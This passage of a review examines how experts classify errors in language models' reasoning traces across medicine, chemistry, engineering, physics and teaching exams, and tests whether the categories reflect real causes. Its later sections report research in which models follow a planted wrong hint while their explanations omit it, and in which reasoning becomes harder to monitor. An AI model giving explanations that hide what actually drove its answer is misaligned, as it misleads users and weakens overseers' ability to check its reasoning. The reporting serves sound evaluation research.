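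They also limited which labels could appear together. A response could receive both "misread evidence" and "decision conflicts with the evidence" only if each had independent support. In one case, a chemist needed a representative sample from a mixture of solid and liquid. The model proposed filtering out the solid and analysing only the clear liquid, which the experts labelled a conflict between evidence and decision. If a wrong method followed from a wrong diagnosis, they didn't add a separate label for the method. This avoids counting one mistake twice, as do labels for inherited errors in step-by-step grading.

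### Categories from outside the data

Instead of starting with free notes, researchers can take categories from an established body of knowledge. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MOLERR2FIX*, did this in part. Five models described molecules, and chemists matched the models' typical failures to the official rules for naming and indexing chemical compounds. This gave six types of error. Across 525 molecules, the chemists found 1,193 errors:

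- 318 wrong chemical groups within the molecule
- 303 wrong classes of compound
- 220 wrong parent or derived compounds
- 152 wrong counts or chain lengths
- 111 wrong three-dimensional arrangements
- 89 wrong position numbers

With categories like these, chemists can settle many disputes by checking the molecule against a published rule, and another team can use the same standard. But the rules cover how to identify and name a molecule, so they offer little help with a faulty argument about how it will react. The study also graded descriptions of molecules, not the reasoning that led to them.

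The counts are still somewhat uncertain, even with its larger sample. The difference between 318 and 303 could easily be due to chance. Experts marked more than two errors per molecule, and the marked passages averaged 420 characters in descriptions that averaged 652, so many of the passages must overlap. Experts who divided those passages differently could have reached a different total.

Another ready-made list, used in medicine, is the set of biases that psychologists have described in human judgement. Diyasena and colleagues combined ten of these biases with five kinds of "hallucination", or false output, from work on language models. Their reviewers had definitions and examples for all 15 categories but used only nine to classify the 46 errors.

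Some of the unused categories may just be rare, but the "framing effect" could hardly have appeared at all. It occurs when someone chooses differently because of how the same facts are presented, for instance as a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. Each exam question had only one wording, so reviewers couldn't see whether a different wording would have changed the answer.

The borrowed list also makes fine distinctions that the data may not support. Anchoring (one of the 46 errors), confirmation bias (five), premature closure (three) and satisficing (one) all involve settling on an answer without giving other evidence or options enough weight. Together they account for ten errors, close to the counts for the two most common categories, misread input (12) and availability bias (11). Someone who built categories from free notes might well have grouped all four into one.

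A familiar category name can also imply a cause that reviewers can't observe. "Availability bias" here means choosing a diagnosis because it is familiar or probably common in the model's training data. The reviewers saw only the answer and its explanation, so they could tell that a diagnosis was unlikely, but not why the model favoured it.

### Trying the categories on new cases

A taxonomy usually fits the traces it came from because experts kept revising it until it did, so new cases are needed to check whether it works more widely. Martin-Boyle and colleagues recruited ten more scientists, each of whom wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. The scientists first commented freely on the model's answers, then worked through a checklist based on the schema.

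All seven categories came up in the free comments, but the team had to add three kinds of invented content to the detailed list beneath them: false mathematics, false technical claims and false background knowledge. The broad categories therefore held up better than the detailed list. The test was fairly lenient, because all ten scientists came through the same NASA research centre's networks and the team that built the schema also coded their comments.

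The checklist changed what the scientists found. Only one mentioned invented citation details without prompting, but eight identified them with the checklist. A list can help experts notice errors they would otherwise overlook, so counts from free notes and counts from a checklist aren't comparable. Some patterns were rare with or without the checklist. Nobody flagged misordered events, for example, although they were one of the original team's 20 patterns.

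A stricter test is whether a separate team can use the categories for a different task. Stalp, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Comparing clinical decision-making between colposcopists and large language models*, using a taxonomy that *Beyond Accuracy* (2024) derived from GPT-4's wrong answers to US medical exam questions. The taxonomy has seven types of error in three groups (reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension), plus a fourth group of "non-errors" for responses that are medically reasonable despite the wrong answer or that a reviewer can't classify.

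Stalp and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 on 23 cases of abnormal cells or cancer of the cervix, giving them the German treatment guidelines as well. Some parts of the wrong answers didn't clearly fit one of the seven detailed error types, so they reported only the four top-level groups. ChatGPT-4o's seven wrong answers received labels for four reasoning errors, two knowledge errors and one non-error. ChatGPT-5's eight wrong answers received ten labels: four reasoning errors, two knowledge errors, one reading error and three non-errors.

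The main difficulty was that the models had documents to consult, unlike GPT-4 in the original exam study. Reviewers could label a claim that the guidelines didn't support as either an unsupported medical claim (a knowledge error) or invented information (a reading error). Using broader groups didn't settle this, because the two labels belong to different groups. Stalp and colleagues therefore added a rule to count unsupported claims about the guidelines as knowledge errors and keep the reading label for mistakes about the patient's case.

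The "non-error" group was useful in one case where medical practice had moved ahead of the guidelines. Both models mentioned a recent trial of less extensive surgery for cervical cancer. ChatGPT-4o relied on the trial and chose the reference answer, although it had been told to use the guidelines. ChatGPT-5 followed the guidelines and got the question wrong. The reviewers labelled ChatGPT-5's response reasonable, so it was not counted as a reasoning error.

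## What does a reviewed trace show that answer accuracy misses?

Reviewed traces show how often right answers come with flawed reasoning, and how much of the reasoning behind wrong answers is sound. They can also distinguish models with the same score and show which kinds of error remain as models improve. Most flaws behind right answers don't affect the answer, which raises the question of whether they are worth finding.

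### Right answers with flawed working

OpenAI's GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, answered a well-known diagnostic quiz about as accurately as physicians who couldn't look anything up. In *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave it 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, and it got 81.6% right. Nine physicians, each answering questions in one specialty, got 77.8% right without outside resources and 95.2% with them.

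The team asked GPT-4V to write each response in three sections: a description of the image, the medical knowledge the question required, and step-by-step reasoning to an answer. The physicians, who could see the journal's answer and explanation, graded each section as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Of the responses with the right answer, 35.5% had a flaw in at least one section. The image description was flawed in 27.2%, the reasoning in 12.4% and the recalled knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, came from the same disease.

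Some of these flaws were probably trivial, because the guidelines let physicians mark a section "partially correct" for missing a minor detail. Also, only one physician graded each question for the main results. When more physicians graded the 34 questions in general internal medicine, their agreement (kappa) was 0.698 for the reasoning but only 0.470 for the image descriptions, where most of the flaws were.

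The physicians may have missed some flaws. In specialties where physicians answered more questions correctly, they also tended to find more flaws in GPT-4V's responses (a rank correlation of 0.917 across the nine specialties). Stronger physicians may notice more flaws, although the questions also differed by specialty.

The 35.5% figure is for GPT-4V, which is long out of date. Yeadon and colleagues tested much newer models on physics questions and looked for the first false step in 237 traces. Of the 154 traces with a right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. The drop from 35.5% to 16% doesn't measure progress, because the physicians could mark down omissions while the physicists marked only false claims, and the physics questions had no images.

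The physics study also recorded what each of the 24 errors did to the argument.

| Role of the error | Traces |
|---|---|
| It was in an abandoned line of thought, or the model repaired it | 8 |
| It was in an extra claim that the answer didn't need | 7 |
| It was in a number or equation, but the answer came out the same | 7 |
| It was decisive, so the trace gave no valid argument for its answer | 2 |

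One of the decisive errors was in a question about which group of properties changes when a violinist fits a mute to the bridge, and whether the last property in the group, a resonance frequency, goes up or down. The model answered "down" because the *amplitude* falls, which is a different property. The answer was correct because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency, but the model didn't give that reason.

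The other question, from a theory with extra dimensions of space, was how many of a set of values lie below 14. The model's reasoning wrongly treated the non-zero values as exactly equal pairs, so it counted zero and one pair, for a total of three. The two values in that pair are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so three is correct. With a limit of 11.8, the correct count would have been two, but the model's assumption would have allowed only one or three.

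Two decisive errors in 154 right answers is a rate of 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 4.6%. This rate probably underestimates how often a right answer lacks a good argument, because the labelling rules passed traces that skipped the crucial derivation and stated a true result, since they contained no false step. The lead author also had the reference answers available when settling the final labels, which the paper acknowledges could make subtle errors behind right answers easier to miss.

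### Wrong answers with mostly sound working

A grader needs the intermediate values of a correct solution to measure how much of the working behind a wrong answer was right. *EngTrace* has those values because it generates its problems from code.

Each of its 150 templates is a short program that engineers wrote from standard textbooks. The program picks realistic numbers, writes a question and works out the full solution. Chemical, civil, electrical, industrial and mechanical engineering have 30 templates each.

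One civil engineering template asks for the peak flow of rainwater from a plot of land. Suppose that 4 hectares of the plot are paved, with a runoff coefficient of 0.8, and 6 hectares are grass, with a coefficient of 0.3. Rain falls at 54 millimetres an hour. The solution passes through three values:

- The total area is 4 + 6 = 10 hectares.
- The average coefficient is (0.8 × 4 + 0.3 × 6) / 10 = 0.50.
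- The peak flow is 0.50 × 54 × 10 / 360 = 0.75 cubic metres per second.

These values are called milestones, and *milestone coverage* is the share of them that a response reaches. A response that found 10 and 0.50 but gave the flow as 0.57 would have a coverage of two thirds and score zero for its answer. A program searches the whole response for each value, accepting a difference of up to 0.5% or a change of units. If it can't find a value, a model grader decides whether the response reached it in another form.

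An error in a template would recur in every problem made from it, so the team checked the templates in three ways. A program tested each one at 500 random settings, and three models reviewed the code and some sample problems. Then three engineers in each branch reviewed that branch's 30 templates, mixed with four others containing planted errors, such as a wrong constant. The engineers solved a problem from each template by hand before seeing the solution.

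Each of the fifteen engineers rejected all four errors planted in their branch. A majority of reviewers also rejected 15 of the 147 templates that the models had passed. The team revised the faulty templates and returned each one to its three reviewers until all three approved. This process took six rounds.

Eleven models answered 2,250 problems each, 15 from every template. The four lowest-scoring models scored between 81% and 94%, and their incorrect responses still included 46% to 59% of the milestones. Coincidence explains little of this, because at most 17.5% matched when the team compared the same responses with the milestones of a different problem from the same template.

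A trace with a single mistake can have very low coverage, because one slip in the first line can make every later value wrong. Coverage of about half therefore doesn't mean that about half of each derivation was sound. Up to a quarter of these models' wrong answers contained every milestone. Some of those may have been only slightly off, since the test for a final answer was usually stricter than the test for a milestone.

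Expert readers can judge the method as well as the values. The table gives the label that at least two of the three engineers chose for each of the 137 wrong answers.

| Error | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemma 4 26B | gpt-oss-20b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 12 | 29 | 28 | 18 | 87 |
| Wrong formula or principle | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 23 |
| Wrong setup or assumption | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
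| Wrong sign or direction | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Invented value or equation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| No error | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| All answers read | 19 | 39 | 39 | 40 | 137 |

The engineers worked through a fixed list of questions that ended with calculation, so they labeled a trace as a calculation error only if they had found nothing wrong with the setup, formula, units or signs. So in 87 of the 137 traces (64%), the model had used the right method but made a mistake in the arithmetic or algebra. Conceptual errors were more common on harder problems. Excluding "no error" verdicts, calculation errors made up 92% of the engineers' labels on easy problems and about 60% on the rest.

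The models' results on different versions of the same problem also suggest slips rather than ignorance. The weakest model, gpt-oss-20b, solved all 15 versions for only 31% of the 150 templates. But a model that didn't know the method for a template would probably fail all 15 versions, and no model did that on more than five templates.

Different models also benefited from different kinds of help. When the team supplied the governing equations with the questions, gpt-oss-20b improved from 81.0% to 87.8%, partly because fewer of its responses reached the length limit. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini, which made fewer conceptual errors, hardly changed. Reasoning before answering helped GPT-5.4 mini far more, raising its score from 85.2% to 96.9%. Access to a Python interpreter, which can prevent arithmetic errors, made no difference to that model, but it used the interpreter on only 18% of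 the problems.

Some models work through much of a problem but fail to give a complete answer. Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL-32B, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first, on *KMMMU*, a benchmark of 3,466 illustrated questions from Korean exams. Reasoning raised the score in mathematics and statistics from 43.9% to 49.9%, but the reasoning version failed some questions that the direct version got right.

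The team inspected 25 of these reversals in mathematics and statistics. In 18 of them, the reasoning version had developed a plausible or partly correct solution but stopped before reaching a complete final answer. The team also inspected 25 reversals each in engineering and the natural sciences. There, the more common problem was that the model matched a few details to a familiar device or type of curve, then worked out a coherent solution to the wrong problem.

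The 18 cases are a share of the reversals, not of all the model's failures in mathematics. "Plausible" is also a weaker verdict than the engineers' finding that every stage before the calculation was correct. A trace that stops early doesn't show why it stopped, and sometimes the reason is a length limit. On 99 of the 2,250 *EngTrace* problems, GLM-5.3 used up its 32,768-token limit and returned nothing. It ranked seventh of the eleven models, but it would rank first if only the responses that stated an answer counted.

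### Equal scores, different derivations

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly the same answer accuracy on the engineering problems, 98.8% and 98.7%, but their written solutions differ in how often the arithmetic is wrong.

A program recalculated each line of arithmetic it could read and flagged any result that didn't follow from the numbers beside it. For example, it would flag a line that gave 0.92979 to the power of 2/3 as 0.95300, when the correct value is 0.95263. It flagged at least one line in 14.3% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers, but only 0.6% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's. Engineers checked samples of flags from all eleven models and confirmed 171 of 189 as real slips.

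Claude Sonnet 5 also shows more arithmetic, with 5.3 readable calculations per response compared with 3.3, so it has more chances to make a mistake. But this explains only a small part of the gap, because its flag rate per calculation is still about fifteen times as high.

All the flagged lines in this comparison were in solutions with the right answer, so they don't show that Claude Sonnet 5 is worse at engineering. Both models reason before they write the solution, and the program read only the solution. Claude Sonnet 5 may have found the right value while reasoning and then written a line that doesn't quite produce it, in which case the fault would be in the explanation and not the calculation. Someone checking the solution by hand would still find lines that don't work out.

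The flags are a reasonable place to look for flaws in solutions to this kind of problem, but they miss many. When the fifteen engineers graded 300 solutions from other models step by step, they found 178 false steps in solutions with right answers, and 175 of those were calculation errors. The arithmetic program caught only 43% of the false steps.

Milestone coverage measures how closely a response follows one particular solution, so a correct derivation can score low. One problem is to find a fluid's vorticity, a measure of local spin, at a point where *x* is 1.3, given formulas for the fluid's velocity. The benchmark's solution calculates two rates of change at that point, 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts the second from the first to get 3.9. One model first simplified the expression to 3*x*, then wrote 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. Its solution was correct and arguably neater, but its coverage was one third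 because it stated only the last of the three milestones.

The same effect explains an apparent lead for Claude Sonnet 5. When only milestones found by direct matching count, its coverage is 90.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's is 86.1%, a statistically significant difference. Without the milestones that a response's own route didn't need, the figures are 98.4% and 98.2%. Claude Sonnet 5 writes out more of the expected intermediate values, but the two models reach the values they need about equally often.

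High coverage doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. The hydraulic radius of a channel is the area of the flowing water divided by the length of wall and bed that the water touches. The researchers took a correct solution and reversed the stated rule to length divided by area, but left the calculation, 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864, unchanged. The solution still contained every milestone, and its arithmetic and answer were still correct. They planted 60 misstatements of this kind in different solutions, and their numerical checks caught none of them. A grader has to know the rule to notice that it is reversed.

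### The mix of errors as models improve

An error taxonomy can also show what is left to fix once a model gets most questions right. *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 10,012 questions from exams for teachers in the United States, China and India. The questions cover school subjects, general principles of teaching, and how to teach a particular subject, including how to work out what a pupil has misunderstood.

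Experts examined 150 wrong multiple-choice answers from each of three models and identified the main cause of each error. Four of the eight categories covered mistakes about teaching: mistakes about the learner, general teaching principles, the education system, and how to teach a specific subject. These made up 17.3% of the errors from Qwen3.6-27B, the weakest of the three models, and 52.0% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest. Failures of basic recall and perception made up 46.6% of Qwen's errors and under 6% of Gemini's.

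A category's share of errors can rise just because other errors disappear, so a larger share of teaching errors doesn't show that the stronger model is worse at teaching. Suppose a weak model makes 100 errors on a test, 20 of them about teaching, and a strong model makes 30 errors, 15 of them about teaching. The share of teaching errors rises from 20% to 50% even though their number falls from 20 to 15.

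The models' average scores allow a rough estimate of what happened in this study.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 91.4% | 96.3% |
| Errors per 1,000 questions | 86 | 37 |
| Share of errors about teaching | 17.3% | 52.0% |
| Errors about teaching per 1,000 questions | 15 | 19 |
| Other errors per 1,000 questions | 71 | 18 |

The difference between 15 and 19 is too small to interpret. With 150 errors sampled from each model, the two estimates have overlapping margins of error, and the average scores include partial credit for written answers, which the experts didn't examine. The fall in other errors from 71 to 18 is much too large to dismiss in that way. Errors about teaching seem to have stayed at about the same level while three quarters of the others disappeared, which fits the paper's claim that skill at teaching a subject doesn't improve automatically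 as models get better at everything else. But gaps in subject knowledge were the largest category for every model, at 32% to 40%.

Faulty questions could account for part of the change. None of the eight categories covered a defective question or a wrong reference answer. If one question in 100 had a wrong reference answer, that could produce about 10 errors per 1,000 questions for each model, which is a larger share of Gemini's 37 than of Qwen's 86. Experts who had to categorize such a case might well have chosen a category about teaching, where the right answer is often more debatable than in chemistry.

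As models improve, the mix of errors doesn't change in the same way in every field. In the engineers' readings, gpt-oss-20b had the largest share of conceptual errors, 18 of 40 (45%), while the three stronger models had between 18% and 26%. The better models' remaining errors in engineering were mostly slips, while those in teaching involved harder questions of judgement. This contrast is tentative because the engineering samples are small, with only 19 wrong answers from Claude Sonnet 5, but it suggests that a taxonomy from one field is a poor guide to the errors better models will still make in another.

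### Do flaws matter when the answer is right?

Reviewers could be spending expensive hours on harmless mistakes if 22 of the 24 errors in physics traces with right answers made no difference to the argument. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides larger-scale evidence for this objection. It maps how the steps in 1,260 traces depend on one another, with an arrow from each step to the later steps that use it. Following the arrows from an error shows whether it reaches the final answer.

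In the traces of three open reasoning models, 79.6% of the erroneous steps didn't connect to the final answer. Another 6.0% fed into a right answer and 14.4% into a wrong one. Many of the unconnected errors came from approaches the model had abandoned.

The exact percentages are uncertain because models drew most of the arrows and judged whether the steps were correct. The researchers mapped 31 traces by hand, and the best model's arrows matched theirs only moderately well (an F1 score of 0.646, where 1 is a perfect match). If the model left out an arrow, an error that did affect the answer could look unused. The percentages also count steps, so a single detour with thirty false steps counts thirty times. The models are also fairly old by now, including DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025.

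Even so, the objection is largely right for someone who only wants the answer. An error that the model abandoned in its raw reasoning, which the user may never see, is no reason to distrust the result. Reviewers can allow for this by recording each error's effect, as the physicists' study did, and by not counting errors as serious if the model corrected them or didn't use them.

People often use a model's explanation to decide whether to trust its answer. In the GPT-4V study, the physicians got 46 questions wrong when they couldn't look anything up. GPT-4V got 36 of those right, but the published totals imply that it also got 28 questions wrong that the physicians had got right. A physician who always deferred to it would therefore have gained only eight correct answers overall. To do much better, the physician would have to tell the good advice from the bad, and the explanation is the obvious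 thing to judge it by. If the explanation misdescribes the image, the physician may reject a correct diagnosis, or learn to overlook the kind of mistake that signals a wrong one.

An engineering student who reads a trace that defines the hydraulic radius as length divided by area gets the correct answer to that exercise, but also a wrong formula to use on the next one. The seven physics traces with errors in extra claims carry a similar risk, because a reader could remember those claims even though the answer didn't need them.

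People also reuse worked solutions with new numbers, and an error that made no difference the first time may then change the result. In the creatinine example, getting 90 instead of 80 didn't matter for a threshold of 50, but it would put the patient on the wrong side of the threshold for a drug with a cutoff of 85.

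## Do the categories name the real causes of failure?

Experts who read a trace can usually establish only that it contains an error, even though the error's category in a taxonomy often looks like a reason for the wrong answer. In the MedQA lung cancer case, a physician can compare the trace with the question and confirm that the trace dwelt on asbestos and neglected the patient's smoking. If that neglect caused the wrong answer, the model would have answered differently had it given smoking its proper weight, but the trace doesn't show whether it would have. The model may have produced the same text by favouring its answer from the start, perhaps because asbestos and lung disease often appear together in its training text, and then writing an argument to fit.

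A reviewer who calls an error decisive is judging the logic of the written argument. But whether the error caused the answer depends on what the model would have written without it, and finding that out takes an experiment.

### Rerunning the model from one step

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes one such experiment, which measures how much a single step changed the likely outcome. The researchers had the model finish the trace 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. The experiment resembles the test of a step's utility, except that the researchers counted how often the model reached its original final answer, whether or not that answer was right.

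In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have set the problem up wrongly. The first check had no effect on the outcome. The second revealed a wrong sign in a point's position and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences were worded almost alike, so a reader would have had little reason to treat them differently.

Model graders also struggled to identify the steps that mattered. After special training, they reached about half the maximum score that measurement noise allowed on traces with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% of that maximum on traces with right answers. The study covered mathematics problems and small models, and no human experts took part. A physician might do better on a clinical trace, but couldn't use medical knowledge to predict what the model would have written next.

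Some results are more encouraging for error taxonomies. Something in the trace usually did make a difference, since the models were seldom headed for their wrong answer from the start (12.4% of wrong responses from a model that reasoned at length, and 1% to 3% from models that didn't). But for the model that reasoned at length, the shift towards the wrong answer was gradual in 59% of wrong responses, and a single step accounted for at least half of the shift in only 24%. A taxonomy that assigns one main error to each trace may name a single cause where there were several.

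Reruns can also miss a real cause. If a model has learned a false rule and applies it on every attempt, the continuations from just before the error will repeat it, and the step will appear to have had no effect. Reruns are therefore better at detecting occasional slips than false rules the model applies consistently.

### Supplying what the model lacks

Researchers can test for misconceptions and gaps by giving the model what a category implies is missing. If "knowledge gap" names a real cause, supplying the knowledge should correct the errors with that label and leave the others mostly unchanged.

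Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran this test on chemistry questions in *ChemExplain*. Their benchmark has 1,180 multiple-choice questions, each with a drawing of a molecule or reaction and an observed effect, such as a compound's resistance to oxidation. The four options attribute the effect to different features of the drawing, for example bulky groups of atoms shielding the part of the molecule that would otherwise oxidise. The reference answers come from explanations in published papers.

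A chemistry faculty member read three models' wrong answers to 600 of the questions and sorted them into three categories:

- In a *perception error*, the model misidentifies or overlooks a feature of the drawing.
- In a *knowledge gap*, it sees the features but lacks the chemistry that links them to the effect.
- In an *attribution error*, it sees the features and knows the chemistry but chooses the wrong feature as the main explanation.

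OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest of the twelve models tested, made 140 errors on these questions: 10 in perception, 30 in knowledge and 100 (71.4%) in attribution. Three experts independently reclassified all 850 wrong answers from the three models and agreed on the category in 96.5% of cases.

This agreement shows that the chemists read the traces in the same way, but they could all have been wrong about the causes. The attribution category is especially doubtful. Every wrong answer names the wrong feature, so the experts classify an error as attribution when they see no earlier fault in the trace. If a model had misread the drawing but the text didn't show it, they would have put that error in this category too.

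Chen and colleagues therefore retested GPT-5.4 and a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the questions each had failed, adding one or both of two kinds of help, neither of which ranked the options. The first was a description of every feature the options mentioned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted these descriptions without seeing the reference answers and was instructed not to use comparative words such as "stronger". A chemist who also didn't know the reference answers accepted 421 of the 440 descriptions and revised 19, and a second chemist revised three more. The second kind of help was a short, expert-checked statement for each option, explaining how its feature could produce the effect and under what conditions.

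Each model answered every question three times under each of four conditions, and its majority answer counted. The table shows how many of the original errors each model corrected.

| Model | Type of error | Original errors | Same prompt again | With descriptions | With knowledge | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Perception | 10 | 20% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | Knowledge | 30 | 17% | 23% | 70% | 77% |
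| GPT-5.4 | Attribution | 100 | 14% | 17% | 16% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Perception | 60 | 15% | 70% | 17% | 77% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Knowledge | 90 | 13% | 18% | 66% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Attribution | 150 | 12% | 15% | 14% | 16% |

Giving the models descriptions corrected most perception errors, and giving them knowledge corrected most knowledge gaps, but neither helped much with the other category. The models corrected 12% to 20% of their errors when they answered the same prompt again. The 19% correction rate for attribution errors falls within that range, so it isn't evidence that the intervention for those errors helped.

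The selective effect makes this good evidence about causes. A remedy can work without revealing the cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. But if the descriptions had given away the answers, or just made the models more careful, they should have reduced all three kinds of error. On 100 control questions that both models had originally answered correctly, the help changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point. The evidence is weakest for GPT-5.4's perception errors, because there were only ten, but Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same pattern on sixty.

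Hidden misreadings and missing knowledge can't explain most of the attribution errors. With both kinds of help, GPT-5.4 corrected 19 of the 100, compared with 14 on the rerun. The 95% confidence interval for that five-point difference runs from about −3 to 13, which rules out a gain close to those in the other two categories. These errors are classed as failures to judge which feature matters most, but none of the conditions supplied that judgment, so the label could still cover several different causes.

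Faulty reference answers could be one cause of failure, though probably not the main one. Eight chemists answered the 600 questions without seeing the source papers, and 90 of GPT-5.4's 100 attribution errors were on questions where at least five of the chemists chose the reference answer.

A chemist who examined the 100 traces noticed that GPT-5.4 often preferred a common chemical explanation, such as a carbonyl group pulling electrons away, to a less common one that the drawing supported. This preference may be another cause of failure. Chen and colleagues then wrote a prompt that told models to tie each option to evidence in the drawing before choosing, and it raised the accuracy of three weaker models by 3.1 to 5.3 percentage points. That fits the chemist's observation, but the prompt could also have reduced perception errors by making the models examine the drawing more closely. The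 paper reports only overall accuracy for this experiment, so it doesn't show which errors the prompt prevented.

The main test also gives a rough estimate of how much a remedy would help. With both kinds of help, GPT-5.4 corrected 30 more of its errors than on the rerun, and Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 95 more. Better image reading and more chemical knowledge would therefore help the weaker model about three times as much. A developer couldn't base that estimate on the category counts without evidence that errors in each category respond to the matching kind of help.

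The extra equations in *EngTrace* and the corrective hints in *CALM Before the STORM* were interventions too, but their gains were in overall accuracy. Some categories are harder to test than a knowledge gap because it isn't obvious what the model lacks. For "premature closure", researchers could require the model to compare several diagnoses before choosing one, but they would then need to check whether errors with that label fell more than other errors.

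### The MedQA steering experiment

Liu and colleagues, who built the MedQA taxonomy, changed a model's internal activity instead of its prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents that activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. Researchers can strengthen a feature while the model is running and see how the model's output changes.

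The team trained the autoencoder on activity from one layer of a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and looked for features that were most active around words typical of reasoning. Strengthening selected features raised the model's accuracy from 0.568 to 0.597 on MedQA and from 0.708 to 0.739 on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts. A smaller gain on a third benchmark was not statistically significant.

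Two reviewers sorted the 15 top features into five groups by what they seemed to do, and several groups resembled categories in the error taxonomy. For example, one group appeared to keep the model's answers in line with clinical protocols, and the taxonomy has a subcategory for departures from diagnostic protocol. If the two share more than similar wording, strengthening the features in that group should reduce protocol errors in particular.

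The experiment doesn't show whether steering corrected any specific category of error. Liu and colleagues measured the steered model's accuracy, the length of its traces and its false statements, but they didn't sort its errors into the taxonomy's categories before and after steering. The categories also came from the errors of o1, a far more accurate model, and a model that fails more than 40% of the questions may well fail for other reasons. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and draw the same conclusion about their results.

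The same two reviewers had also labelled the errors. Because they had recently classified mistakes as departures from protocol, they may have seen protocols in a feature's activity more readily than another reader would. Reviewers who had never seen the taxonomy could have given a more independent comparison.

The gain in accuracy may not even have come from what the features represent, because the team didn't try strengthening random features. Steering also made the traces longer, and the extra reasoning might have helped by itself. Liu and colleagues doubt this because, within each condition, longer traces were no more likely to end in a right answer. But models tend to write more on harder questions, which could hide a benefit from length. A more informative experiment would classify the small model's own errors, strengthen one group of features at a time, and compare the results with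 those for random features.

### When the trace leaves out the cause

Interventions can also reveal causes that a trace doesn't mention. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 MedQA questions, then repeated the questions with a hint that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

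An expert who read one of those explanations without the prompt would see a medical argument for a wrong diagnosis. They might label the error "gives too much weight to the wrong details", which could describe the text fairly. But in most cases the model had answered correctly without the hint, so the hint probably caused the failure, and no category built from the explanations would include the hint.

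Exam questions don't normally come with hints, so these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary traces omit a cause. The researchers also detected mentions of the hint by searching for fixed word patterns, which could miss subtle mentions. A less obvious influence, putting the right answer in position B in every worked example in the prompt, hardly ever led the models to choose B wrongly on the next question.

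Another of the paper's tests is harder to interpret. The models explained each answer in up to five steps, and each step quoted the part of the question it relied on. The researchers hid one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps, which they took as a sign that the answers often didn't depend on the explanations. But if one of a patient's five signs of a disease were hidden, a careful physician would often make the same diagnosis from the other four. The researchers note that hiding one passage at a time can't detect steps that matter only in combination.

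The rerun method gives related evidence without hiding anything. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, a small model judged who was in the wrong in 100 everyday disputes. Without a hint, 58% of its traces contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely verdict. When the prompt suggested a verdict, the model agreed with it 95% of the time, and only 15% of the traces contained such a step. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but the verdict was usually settled before it started. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an even clearer case, in which a misleading hint changed the final answer but left the trace nearly the same, so an expert comparing the traces with and without the hint would find almost nothing to label.

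*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of grading schemes, concludes that experts' scores for correctness and completeness can't replace a test of causation. An explanation can get full marks on both even if it didn't produce the answer.

Traces are more reliable on some tasks than on others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the trace's influence on the answer varied widely across tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues, who found that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written reasoning to solve the problem. This is encouraging for expert review, which mostly deals with hard questions.

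The range of questions that require written reasoning is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to improvements in the underlying models, so the trend may well continue.

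This means that more wrong answers will come from mistakes that appear nowhere in the text. A model can still write a numbered solution on request, and experts can still check whether each step is true, but the solution may be a reconstruction, and its first false step may not be where the model went wrong. Tests like the one in *ChemExplain* are less vulnerable to this problem because they compare a model's answers with and without help. They would work even if the model wrote only its answer, although experts would then need another way to sort the errors beforehand.

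### Using a taxonomy without causal claims

Many uses of an error taxonomy don't depend on knowing what caused the errors. If physicians find that a model's explanations often misstate how drugs work, a hospital can warn its staff to check those statements. The warning is just as useful if the model chose its answer first and wrote the explanation afterwards. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) similarly tests whether the steps in a trace contradict one another, without assuming that they record how the model reached its answer.

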